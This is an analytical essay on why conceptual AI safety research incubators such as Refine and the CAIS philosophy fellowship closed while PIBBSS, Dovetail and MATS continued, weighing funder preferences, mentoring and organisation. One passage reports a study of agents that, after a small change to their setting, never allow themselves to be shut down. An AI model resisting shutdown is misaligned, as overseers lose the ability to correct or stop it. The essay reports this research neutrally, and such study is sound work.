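Higher mentor pay and longer programs cost money, so an incubator's chances also depend on what funders want to support. Critics of AI safety funding argue that funders favor work whose results are easy to evaluate, and that this preference gradually leaves conceptual research underfunded, even if nobody intends it.

According to this argument, funders rely on results they can check because they can't fully assess the work they have to judge. Experiments can often provide such results within months, but theory usually can't. Funding therefore shifts toward experiments, which creates more jobs in experimental work and draws newcomers to it. A program for conceptual researchers then has trouble renewing its grant, and its graduates have trouble finding anyone to pay them.

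This can happen even if a funder doesn't dislike theory. Suppose she thinks any new project has a 20% chance of being valuable. She funds three-month trials of one experimental and one theoretical project, and will renew a grant only if she is at least 40% sure the project is valuable. Within three months, a valuable experimental project produces a convincing result 80% of the time, and a worthless one does so by luck 20% of the time. Such a result raises her estimate from 20% to 50% (0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16)), so she renews the grant.

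A valuable theoretical project is slower, so it has only a 30% chance of producing a convincing result during the trial, compared with 20% for a worthless one. A convincing result raises the funder's estimate that the project is valuable from 20% to only 27% (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16)), and the lack of one lowers it to 18%. In either case, she doesn't give the theorists a second grant.

If funders prefer research with quick, measurable results, they will pay for first cohorts and turn down second ones. Two programs each ran only once, which fits that pattern but also fits most of the other explanations. A funder's refusal to pay for a second cohort would be much better evidence.

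### How grantmakers judge theory they can't follow

Grantmakers admit they often can't measure what they fund. A commenter on *Review of Past Grants*, a post about a $100,000 grant for a video game, warned donors that nobody has analyzed long-term projects as rigorously as GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has analyzed global health. The commenter advised anyone who wanted grants to be that easy to evaluate not to give to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

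The LTFF funded Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical alignment research without being able to check her results. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated her 2023 application, wrote in the grant report by Bergal and colleagues that he had engaged relatively little with her research agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a relatively straightforward way. He relied on good references and on comments by Kosoy that seemed to him to show a deep understanding of alignment. He guessed that her work would expose mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, but said he was deferring to other people and didn't much trust his own prediction. The grant covered half her pay for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work, paid the other half. The LTFF had made her a similar grant in late 2020, so this was effectively a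 renewal.

The same fund gave Alex Turner three grants, in 2020, 2021 and 2022, totaling $91,500. The first two were for formal work on why AI systems might seek power and how to limit their side effects. Habryka strongly disagreed with Turner's choice of directions, but he thought the work was good and had found more insight in it than he expected. In 2023, the fund approved $220,000 for another year of Turner's research and granted $115,411 to a team he led. The team studied steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. Habryka called this the sort of obvious experiment he would like the field to do much more of.

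The larger sums therefore came as Turner's work became more experimental, as the critics would predict. But the amounts aren't really comparable, because the $220,000 was a full-time salary, the team grant paid several people, and the 2022 grant only topped up a fellowship.

Habryka did worry about legibility when he discussed pay. He wanted stipends below industry salaries, partly to deter people who might apply because they expected to get by with little supervision and "without a ton of legible progress". His concern was abuse, which is easier where progress is hard to see, and he still recommended Kosoy.

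Funders can't easily judge new applicants by reputation instead of results. Kosoy had years of public work and colleagues who would vouch for her, while someone fresh from an incubator has a few forum posts and a reference from the person who ran it. A contest can partly solve this, because judges can compare newcomers' ideas side by side. In 2022, the LTFF paid for a retreat for the winners of a contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, thought the grant was easy to justify because winning the contest was a sign of talent.

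Funders who want numbers can also frustrate people who do technical work. One founder of an engineering-heavy AI safety project later regretted refusing to give funders rough estimates of how much it would reduce risk. The founder had wrongly assumed that smart funders would see the project's value without estimates.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

The best evidence on what funders and employers wanted comes from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 people for it, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. The interviews were anonymous and lasted from half an hour to two hours.

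MATS sorted researchers into three rough types. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments. Most can run experiments, but they choose them based on their own theories. Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but contribute most as managers and communicators.

MATS named Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger as connectors, and Shimi had named both as examples of the kind of researcher he wanted Refine to produce. In MATS's terms, Refine was trying to train connectors, particularly original ones, but almost nobody was hiring them.

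| Employer or funder | First choice | Second choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A backlog of experiments |
| Organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder usually supplies the ideas |
| Organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects to manage |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | A preference for existing directions |

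Academics also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the companies and small organizations did. Most employers would have made an exception for an experienced connector with a record of influential ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organization could use another "big ideas" person, told MATS that the ideas would have to be really good, because many people with ideas didn't have very good ones. MATS thought the field might be attracting too many would-be connectors, because so many were applying to MATS and similar programs.

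The funders told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in "relatively few existing promising research directions" and fewer in "a profusion of speculative new agendas". As examples of existing directions, MATS gave the topics on which Open Philanthropy had requested proposals and the agendas of MATS mentors. MATS inferred that these funders would want independent researchers to think like iterators. It didn't say how many of the 31 interviewees were funders, so only a handful of people may have expressed this preference.

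The interviews are direct evidence only of a dislike of new agendas, which isn't quite the same as a preference for quick results. Kosoy's agenda, for example, is slow and mathematical, but it was established by 2023, so a newcomer who joined it would have satisfied a funder who disliked new agendas but not one who wanted quick results. Such a dislike would have hurt Refine more than the other programs, because Refine existed to produce radically new agendas, while Dovetail's fellows worked within one its founder had laid out.

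MATS did find that legibility matters in choosing people. It suggested comparing two iterators with equal time in academia by how many papers of similar quality they had written, or by how fast they finished a coding test. Its interviewees mostly agreed that the reliable way to identify a connector was long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. The LTFF received 90 applications a month in early 2023. Giving each one even five hours of experts' time would have taken 450 hours a month, or nearly three experts working full-time. Few funders would do this, so would-be connectors are at a disadvantage before funders consider their research.

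Training connectors also takes a lot of other people's time. MATS wrote that connectors improve mainly by discussing AI safety with a range of busy professionals, and that they produce few outputs during training. An inexperienced iterator can be useful to a team much sooner.

### The argument over MATS's report

MATS first published its findings as *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a theorist who had worked at MIRI, read the title as a claim about what alignment needs and objected in the comments. He thought the main direct help anyone could give would come from novel ideas outside the current paradigm, so the field should strongly encourage talented newcomers to look for them. He argued that the field's money, attention and opportunities to collaborate steer newcomers away from that search instead.

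Benson-Tilsen also suggested that funders reason openly about an applicant's qualifications and references, but rely too on a background sense of which kinds of work are important, which they pick up from thousands of small interactions with other people in the field. In his account, that sense counts against paying a bright young person to think about the problem from scratch for three years with little evaluation. Young people hear that nobody funds such work and don't try it, so a funder looking for such applicants correctly sees few. He said that both this account and his belief that such funding was hard to get could be wrong.

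If he is right, the people he worries about never apply for funding, so his account is hard to test with grant records. A lack of rejected applications is only weak evidence against it.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that "talent needs" meant available jobs and funding, and that the report described these without recommending them. He agreed that there were few opportunities for theorists outside the current paradigm, and said that anyone who disliked this should found organizations, support mentees, publish concrete agendas or petition funders. He mostly disagreed that off-paradigm ideas were the main way to help, and said MATS's mix of research agendas reflected its beliefs. He wrote that MATS wanted to keep supporting novel ideas, "but we aren't Refine".

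Kidd doubted that money alone would produce the researchers Benson-Tilsen wanted. Even with much more money, he wasn't sure he would give unconditional stipends of one to three years to people who lacked good mentors, useful feedback, support and, where necessary, access to the most advanced models. He also said agent foundations seemed particularly short of good mentors. His answer attributes part of the problem to a shortage of mentors rather than to funders.

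MATS gave the report its present title and added a footnote saying it believed there were few opportunities for this kind of theory. On another copy of the post, yams and colleagues reminded a reader that the report covered current needs, which might not last.

Joe Collman, the commenter who had once discussed Refine with Shimi, sided with Benson-Tilsen (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He argued that MATS's choice of agendas shows only what it prefers given its incentives and constraints, and that "we aren't Refine" describes MATS without giving a reason. He asked readers to imagine a field with 10,000 researchers in interpretability and ten in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, money and concrete ideas for further work would be in interpretability, even if agent foundations were more promising. A program that trained people for the available jobs would maintain the imbalance.

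Collman thought the same loop applied to legible work, because fast, checkable research looks productive and so more people fund it and join in. He wanted MATS to make the case to funders for whatever it considered most important, because it had more influence than most organizations. He conceded that MATS depended on those funders too and had more to lose. He also doubted that anyone, at Open Philanthropy or elsewhere, had the job of working out how the whole field should divide its efforts.

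Another commenter asked how a theorist without experiments finds out whether a theory is true. Benson-Tilsen answered that human minds are the only ones we have, and that we get the best access to them by thinking carefully about our own thinking. The commenter replied that their own brain misled them at every opportunity, and that they expected the most useful research to begin when someone tries something simple and gets a result they can't explain.

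Whether funders are right to insist on experiments depends on whether careful thought gives theorists reliable feedback. If it does, these funders are missing good work because it is hard for outsiders to recognize. If it doesn't, they are sensibly declining to pay for ideas that nobody can correct. As a compromise, the commenter suggested that theory would probably attract more money if it made predictions about experiments. That would help some conceptual researchers, but not philosophers and others whose questions don't lead to predictions.

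Kidd also proposed funding exploration through PhDs, since a student has several years of guaranteed pay and, with a relaxed supervisor, a lot of freedom. Benson-Tilsen looked at a list of professors interested in AI risk, about a dozen of whom he knew at least slightly, and guessed that one or two would really support a student doing exploratory research. Collman could recommend three or four from the list, if they agreed in advance that the student didn't have to publish. He thought a PhD might make sense for the student as a stable income, but he couldn't see why a funder who wanted new approaches would choose it.

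Kidd then wrote that he would be interested in considering a proposal to restart Refine or something similar. He had money to give away through Manifund, a platform that lets selected individuals make grants, and he had a record of backing unusual programs. The podcast Into AI Safety lists a post of his called *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Benson-Tilsen was willing to help design a new program, work on grant applications and perhaps mentor, but only if someone else took the lead. Collman would have been comfortable running a longer version only if it was flexible enough not to hold participants back. So in 2024 Refine's idea had a possible funder and a possible mentor, but no organizer. Kidd hadn't committed to a grant, and his budget might not have covered a whole cohort, but his interest is evidence against the view that funders' tastes were the main obstacle.

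### Second grants and refused applications

Funders were willing to pay for conceptual programs at least once, since the LTFF and Open Philanthropy between them covered the first cohorts of Refine, Dovetail and the philosophy fellowship. The two funders weren't fully independent, since Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. A change in Open Philanthropy's preferences could therefore have affected small programs that never applied to it.

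If legible results decided who got a second round, the programs with the most to show should have continued.

| Program | Output of the first cohort | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS philosophy fellowship | Eighteen papers, by CAIS's count | No second cohort |
| Refine | About 25 forum posts | No second cohort |
| Dovetail | Eight posts and no papers | An extension, then a larger second round with a new funder |

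The order is the reverse of what a preference for quick, measurable results would predict. Dovetail had the least to show, as its founder openly explained, and it found more money. Three programs are too few to prove anything, and the philosophy papers may not qualify as measurable results. They are easy to count, but a funder may find it as hard to tell whether one helps with alignment as to judge a forum post. Still, a record of papers was clearly neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to run another year.

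No funder is known to have refused any of these programs a second grant, but the LTFF doesn't publish its refusals. It paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications, which implies roughly 550 refusals. A conceptual program could easily be among them. The LTFF's median reply time was 29 days, so a refusal could have reached Shimi in the weeks between the end of Refine's cohort and his retrospective for Conjecture, though the timing would have been tight. The reasons he gave there for closing Refine don't include a refusal.

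Shimi is the only person known to have judged Refine by a quick, countable result. Within weeks of the cohort's end, he scored it 0 out of 5 for radically new agendas. Organizers can absorb a field's standards without any funder imposing them, but this standard was his own and an unusual one. A funder looking for measurable output would more likely have counted the posts.

Funders' preferences may have affected the people who finished these programs more than the programs themselves. Participants needed someone to pay them afterward, as the Long-Term Future Fund had once paid Shimi. If few could expect a salary, running more cohorts would do less good, and an organizer might reasonably stop before being refused funding.

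The LTFF's grants to two of Refine's participants are mixed evidence on whether funders preferred research with quick, measurable results. Bricman's grant was for AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Debate was already a recognized line of research. Leake's work on formal alignment was much closer to what Shimi had hoped for. The other three participants may not have applied.

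MATS conducted its interviews more than a year after Refine closed, so what the interviewees wanted in 2024 can't have directly influenced the decision to close it. They may have wanted the same things in 2022, when funding was easier to get for most of the year, but nobody seems to have conducted comparable interviews then.

### Demand for theory in 2025 and 2026

When MATS repeated its interviews in late 2025, technical organizations still wanted iterators most. But most interviewees expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily work of running experiments. In 2024, interviewees' predictions had shown no consistent direction. MATS also said that training people who set research agendas may be worth more to the field as a whole than training people to work on existing ones. Shimi had made a similar case for Refine in 2022.

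A reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, and worried that the promised jobs for connectors might never appear. MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. Its impression was that AI companies now wanted people who combined the strengths of a connector and an iterator, or at least iterators with excellent judgment about what to try. Both kinds of people still work with experiments, so an agent-foundations researcher who only proves theorems would gain less from the change than MATS's forecast suggests.

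Automation could also weaken the advantage that experiments have with funders. In the earlier example, a worthless experimental project produced a convincing result 20% of the time. If AI tools raised that to 60%, because anyone could generate a polished experiment over a weekend, a good result would lift the funder's estimate only to 25% (0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48)). She would learn slightly less from it than from a good theoretical result. This is speculation, and it assumes the funder can't tell a polished experiment from an important one.

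Incubator graduates face another problem in getting hired. MATS found that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a researcher they trusted. MATS apprentices leave with a reference from an established specialist, whereas Refine's participants left with one from a generalist. Refine's sole purpose was to make its participants independent, but some employers said that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

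Some money for theory became available besides ARIA's support for Dovetail. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend. Most of the 21 topics were experimental, but the list included the theoretical study of why training favors some solutions over others. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, and invited work in fields such as complexity theory and game theory.

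These calls are evidence against a blanket preference for experiments, but they fit the preference for established directions, since each funder listed the topics it wanted. A mathematician with a suitable problem can apply, but an incubator can't easily describe the research its participants will do, because they haven't chosen it yet. Benson-Tilsen had raised this problem in 2024, when he criticized a doctoral fellowship for asking applicants for a technical specification of their research. He wanted funders to pay for work that nobody could specify in advance.

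## Programs that continued and took over the same work

An incubator that can't say what its participants will study is even harder to defend when a larger program seems to train the same people. Absorption, as an explanation for early closure, means that a small program stopped because a larger one appeared to do its job, whether or not the larger one took over any of its staff, money or participants.

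Shimi may have stopped Refine because of SERI MATS even if SERI MATS never did the same work. A program can close because its organizers mistakenly believe another program does the same work. For example, a college might drop its evening Latin class because a nearby university has opened a language center with 500 students. If the center teaches only Spanish and Chinese, the college made a mistake, but the center is still the reason the class ended.

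Shimi named SERI MATS as one of his three reasons for closing Refine. But SERI MATS already existed in April 2022, and he started Refine then because he thought SERI MATS was doing something else.

### What readers asked Shimi

A reader who commented on Conjecture's retrospective doubted that SERI MATS could replace Refine, because it assigned mentors and didn't ask for new agendas. The reader also objected that SERI MATS had recruited almost entirely among effective altruists, rationalists and people already in AI safety, and that it seemed to favor applicants with earlier work or connections in the field. They asked whether someone should fill the gap with a "Refine 2.0".

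Shimi thought the gap was small and mostly in recruitment, which PIBBSS might handle. He expected the material he had shared with the MATS organizers to counter the mentoring a little by teaching participants that wrong ideas can be productive.

He didn't answer the point about new agendas, though creating them had been Refine's whole purpose. He had just questioned that goal in the retrospective, so he may no longer have seen their absence as a gap.

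One reader asked for statistics on earlier SERI MATS cohorts or other programs meant to produce conceptual researchers. Shimi knew of none and guessed that the MATS organizers might have some. His praise of SERI MATS for "scaling conceptual alignment research" was therefore based on impressions and talks with its organizers. Another reader, who had taken part in the 2021–22 MATS pilot, remembered it as more open-ended and more focused on diversity than the later, apprenticeship-style program. If that is accurate, MATS was moving away from Refine's model at about the time Shimi was leaving the work of producing conceptual researchers to it.

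### How much theory MATS took on

MATS grew. Kidd told Into AI Safety that he was one of five participants in the pilot, who did two-month projects after a part-time reading group. The abstract of his talk at the AI safety conference TAIS 2024 gives totals of 213 participants and 47 mentors over five programs. Subtracting the pilot and the two latest cohorts leaves about 85 participants for the second and third programs together.

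| MATS program | Participants | Signs of theory |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | 5 | Open-ended, according to one participant |
| Second and third | About 85 in total | No figures |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | Some agent foundations |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | A few mathematical papers |
| Summer 2026 | About 120 | One track of five |
| Autumn 2026 | No figure | One track of seven |

The summer 2026 figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data. MATS doesn't appear to publish the number of places in theory, so theory's share is a guess. If the autumn cohort is as large as the summer one and each of the seven theory streams takes two or three people, theory would have 14 to 21 places, or 12% to 18% of the cohort. Agent foundations, with one stream, would have two or three, or about 2%. Over a year of three such cohorts, MATS would train six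 to nine people in agent foundations, slightly more than Refine's single cohort of five.

Theory seems to have been a minority interest already in the winter 2023–24 cohort. MATS describes its research areas as interpretability, evaluations of what models can do, and methods for supervising and controlling them, but its list of the cohort's papers includes one that Vanessa Kosoy wrote with a participant, on the running time of a mathematical language for building simple machines. In another paper, related to the off-switch problem, Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna studied whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting will still not resist in a slightly different one. They proved that it won't resist in two cases of interest, but also found natural cases where an arbitrarily small change produces an agent that never shuts down.

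MATS tried to widen its range after that winter. Rocket and colleagues planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to add mentors in AI governance, which isn't the same as adding theorists. MATS once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and, according to Kidd's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. The program kept a theory track, so the name change is weak evidence about its research.

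A more serious difference is that MATS fellows join their mentors' existing agendas, whereas Shimi wanted the newcomers to supply the agendas. MATS aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" and gets it by choosing mentors who disagree with each other.

The contrast is weaker in some of the theory streams MATS advertised for autumn 2026. In the agent-foundations stream, which studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system, fellows settle on a topic with their mentor by the second week. A stream on human reasoning and foresight asks applicants for one or two proposals and aims to nurture "new and missing approaches", a goal similar to Shimi's. The Alignment Research Center's streams are closer to apprenticeships, because mentors choose projects partly to suit the center's goals.

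MATS also produces some independent researchers. After the main program, fellows can apply for a funded extension, and MATS surveyed 18 of the 36 people who took one in 2024. About five months after the extension ended, a third of those surveyed were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programs and 17% had no job. MATS didn't report how many were pursuing their own research direction, so the survey doesn't show whether any of them were the kind of researcher Shimi had in mind.

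The reader who doubted Shimi in 2022 seems to have been right about recruitment. *MATS fellow selection* found that, of all the types of reference, one from an AI safety organization best predicted selection. MATS doesn't require experience in the field, and such referees may be better at spotting talent. But when about 2,200 people compete for 120 places, an outsider without that kind of reference is at a disadvantage, and Refine was looking for outsiders with strange ideas.

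Kidd denied that MATS had taken over Refine's role, telling its critics that "we aren't Refine". In the MATS report, yams and colleagues wrote that the program aimed to continue to "meet the talent needs of safety teams". Collman didn't want MATS to be Refine either, but he thought this was no argument against making, say, 20% of it a Refine-style on-ramp. Twenty percent of the summer 2026 cohort would be 24 people, nearly five times the size of a Refine cohort.

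MATS took over the training of newcomers in existing conceptual agendas, on a small scale, but not the creation of new agendas. MATS taking over this training may still have been part of why Refine closed, because Shimi was content with the job MATS was doing. Being replaced by a larger program is a poor explanation for the end of the CAIS philosophy fellowship, because nobody at CAIS has cited a larger program as a reason, and both MATS and PIBBSS were already running when CAIS opened the fellowship.

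### PIBBSS in its first three rounds

PIBBSS is the best comparison. It began in the same summer as Refine, coexisted with MATS throughout, and ran again in 2023 and 2024.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Location | Remote, with an optional office in Prague | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | Three months in London |
| Known funders | LTFF | LTFF | LTFF, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Cooperative AI Fund, Foresight Institute |
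| Mentor survey | 8 of 10 called it an equal or better use of their time | Favorable comments, no figures | 6 of 8 rated outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher |

In its first round, PIBBSS chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants and paid them $3,000 a month, the same stipend Refine had advertised. About five were philosophers, and most of the others came from physics, neuroscience, biology and economics. Six had almost no earlier contact with AI risk, and ten more knew of it but not of the technical debates. Shimi had wanted such people for Refine but hadn't reached them. PIBBSS also didn't do well at recruiting legal and political theorists or sociologists.

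The fellowship's research was more conceptual than its reputation as a bridge to the sciences might suggest. About five fellows worked on agent foundations, four on complex systems, and two on the nature of minds and brain-inspired AI. The organizers grouped all three areas as work on the conceptual foundations of intelligent systems. These areas had about eleven fellows in total, more than twice as many as Refine had.

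PIBBSS's results were not obviously better than Refine's. Its organizers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows, or 30% to 50%, had made interesting progress on promising research. Counting research bets in the same generous way gives Refine two or three out of five, or 40% to 60%. Organizers graded their own programs and counted different things, so the percentages can't be used to rank the programs. But Shimi scored his cohort 0 out of 5 and stopped, while the PIBBSS organizers called theirs worth repeating and applied for more money. Much of the difference in their decisions comes from what each had promised to deliver.

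PIBBSS's own failure in that round was that little of the progress turned into anything people could read. A reader asked why the organizers praised projects without linking to them, and part of the answer was that many weren't published. The organizers suspected that academic careers had pushed fellows toward slow, paper-like work instead of forum posts. They planned to give the next cohort more structure and to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives.

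The 2023 fellows mostly did what they had planned. According to Nora and Dusan's *Retrospective*, they wrote reports at the start, middle and end of the fellowship, covering their goal, plan, progress and the ways the project might fail. They then presented their work at a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. On average, they had three more years of research experience than the 2022 group. One fellow, an assistant professor of law, published a paper on using liability rules to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

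For the third round, PIBBSS hired a program director and moved the whole fellowship to the office of the London Initiative for Safe AI. The organizers reported more senior fellows, more work ready for publication and more engagement with current machine-learning systems than in 2023. Eight of nine mentors said they were pretty likely or somewhat likely to want to mentor again. The organizers dropped the closing retreat because the budget was short, and later concluded that a clean ending mattered more than they had thought.

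The mentor surveys are encouraging but can't show a trend, because mentors compared the fellowship with other uses of their time in 2022 and rated how good the outcome was in 2024. Four of the 14 mentors didn't answer in 2022. Mentors were also likely to answer favorably, since they had volunteered and had a stake in the results.

The fellowship is still active. The organization behind it, now called Principles of Intelligence, also has a research division, hosted full-time research affiliates from January 2024, and has organized workshops, including one on agent foundations.

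### Why MATS didn't absorb PIBBSS

PIBBSS stayed open alongside MATS, so the presence of a larger program was not enough to close a smaller one. People at MATS also helped PIBBSS. Kidd made a grant to it himself and co-founded the London office it moved into, which many fellows in the MATS extension also used. Some people have taken part in both programs. Liokumovich, who co-wrote the shutdown proof, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 and worked on the mathematics of how models learn.

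Nora and Dusan wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no other program specifically offered people from such fields a way into technical AI safety. Shimi had made a similar claim for Refine when he announced it in April 2022, but had dropped it by November.

PIBBSS may have found it easier to maintain its claim to be different, because anyone can see from a list of fellows that one program admits ecologists and lawyers while another mostly doesn't. Refine claimed to be different because of the research its participants would produce, which nobody can check until years later. In November 2022, Refine and SERI MATS looked like two programs that recruited from the same online communities and taught alignment for a few months.

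### What separates PIBBSS from the programs that stopped

PIBBSS differed from Refine and the philosophy fellowship in at least five ways.

| | PIBBSS | Refine | CAIS philosophy fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Its own organization | Conjecture | Center for AI Safety |
| Mentors | A specialist for most fellows | One generalist | Guest speakers |
| Organizers | Two or more | One | Staff of the center, number unknown |
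| Funders | Several by 2024 | LTFF | Open Philanthropy |
| Output | Papers, talks and some posts | About 25 posts | Eighteen papers, by CAIS's count |

Output is the easiest explanation to dismiss for why some programs continued and others closed. The philosophers' program produced the most papers but had no second cohort. PIBBSS got its second round after a summer that its organizers criticized for producing too little.

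The program's four funders may be a result of its survival rather than evidence that having several funders protects a program when one leaves. The list comes from the third round, and a program that lasts three years has had time to find more donors. Dovetail also survived, with one known funder at a time.

The number of organizers matters more. Nora and Dusan estimated that the 2023 round took about one and a half full-time jobs, split between two people, with outside help. When Shimi left Refine, nobody remained who could run it. MATS also lost its original organizers but recovered. Kidd said that one of them left to help found CAIS, and that he went from participant to organizer of the next round because he had given them a lot of advice. None of Refine's participants took over in this way, although one had found an opportunity in field-building. Dovetail is an exception here too, since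 one man led its first fellowship.

The remaining differences are the host and the mentors. PIBBSS, Dovetail and MATS each have an organization built around the program, and each gives most participants a mentor or a leader's agenda to work under. Refine and the philosophy fellowship had neither. Both features match survival perfectly, so we can't tell from five programs which one matters, if either does. If three of the five programs have a feature by chance, the probability that they are exactly the three survivors is one in ten. With five such independent features, the chance that at least one matches survival is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

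Some evidence from inside PIBBSS weakens the case for mentors. In 2023 a handful of fellows worked on their own projects without a mentor, and Nora and Dusan thought this had "essentially worked well". For this they accepted only people whose direction excited them and who had shown that they could work alone. So the arrangement can work for a few selected people in a cohort where most have mentors, which is close to the 20% on-ramp Collman had in mind. Their experience is much weaker evidence about a program like Refine, in which nobody has a specialist.

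Having its own organization is the more likely reason a program lasted, because such a program continues by default. But the founders' intentions may also explain it, since people who build an organization around a fellowship presumably mean to run it for years. Moving Refine out of Conjecture would have protected it from the company's changes of direction, but Shimi preferred research and might have left anyway.

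### Whether PIBBSS survived by changing its research

The dates don't fit well with the idea that PIBBSS moved from theory to existing machine-learning systems because funding went to experiments. The LTFF paid for six more fellows in March 2023, after a round in which more than half of the fellows worked on conceptual foundations. The 2023 cohort still did a good deal of theory. One fellow, Martín Soto, looked for an algorithm for "updateless" decisions, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything new. He found one with many but not all of the properties he wanted, and mapped which of those properties conflict. PIBBSS had therefore continued past the point at which Refine and the philosophy fellowship stopped before it made the change that its organizers reported in 2024.

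The shift toward machine-learning systems was also modest. By a rough count from the project descriptions, nine of the 20 PIBBSS fellows in 2022 (45%) worked on questions about these systems, compared with seven or eight of the 12 in 2024 (around 60%). The groups were small, and PIBBSS described them differently each time. In 2024, Mateusz Bagiński was still analyzing the concepts behind goals and minds, and Magdalena Wache was writing a formal theory of cause and effect at different levels of abstraction.

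The PIBBSS organizers had their own reason to move closer to machine learning. In 2022, the projects that tried to use ideas from other sciences to align present-day systems had the most trouble, and the few that did well mostly belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organizers responded by planning to teach more of it and by giving more weight to earlier experience with it for such projects. Applicants may also simply have wanted to work on language models, which had become much easier to study by 2024.

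The funders' preferences may still have helped PIBBSS after 2024. Before the 2025 round, the organizers wrote that they would explore raising money for specific research directions, which suits donors who like established topics. In the same report, they promised to balance technical and theoretical work better in future cohorts, which is some evidence against the idea that the program survived by dropping theory.

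PIBBSS never had secure funding. Its cohort shrank from 20 to 12 in two years, and the organizers said they would open applications for 2025 only once they had the money. PIBBSS asked for funding again after each round and took a smaller cohort when it had to, whereas there is no public sign that Shimi asked for a second grant for Refine.
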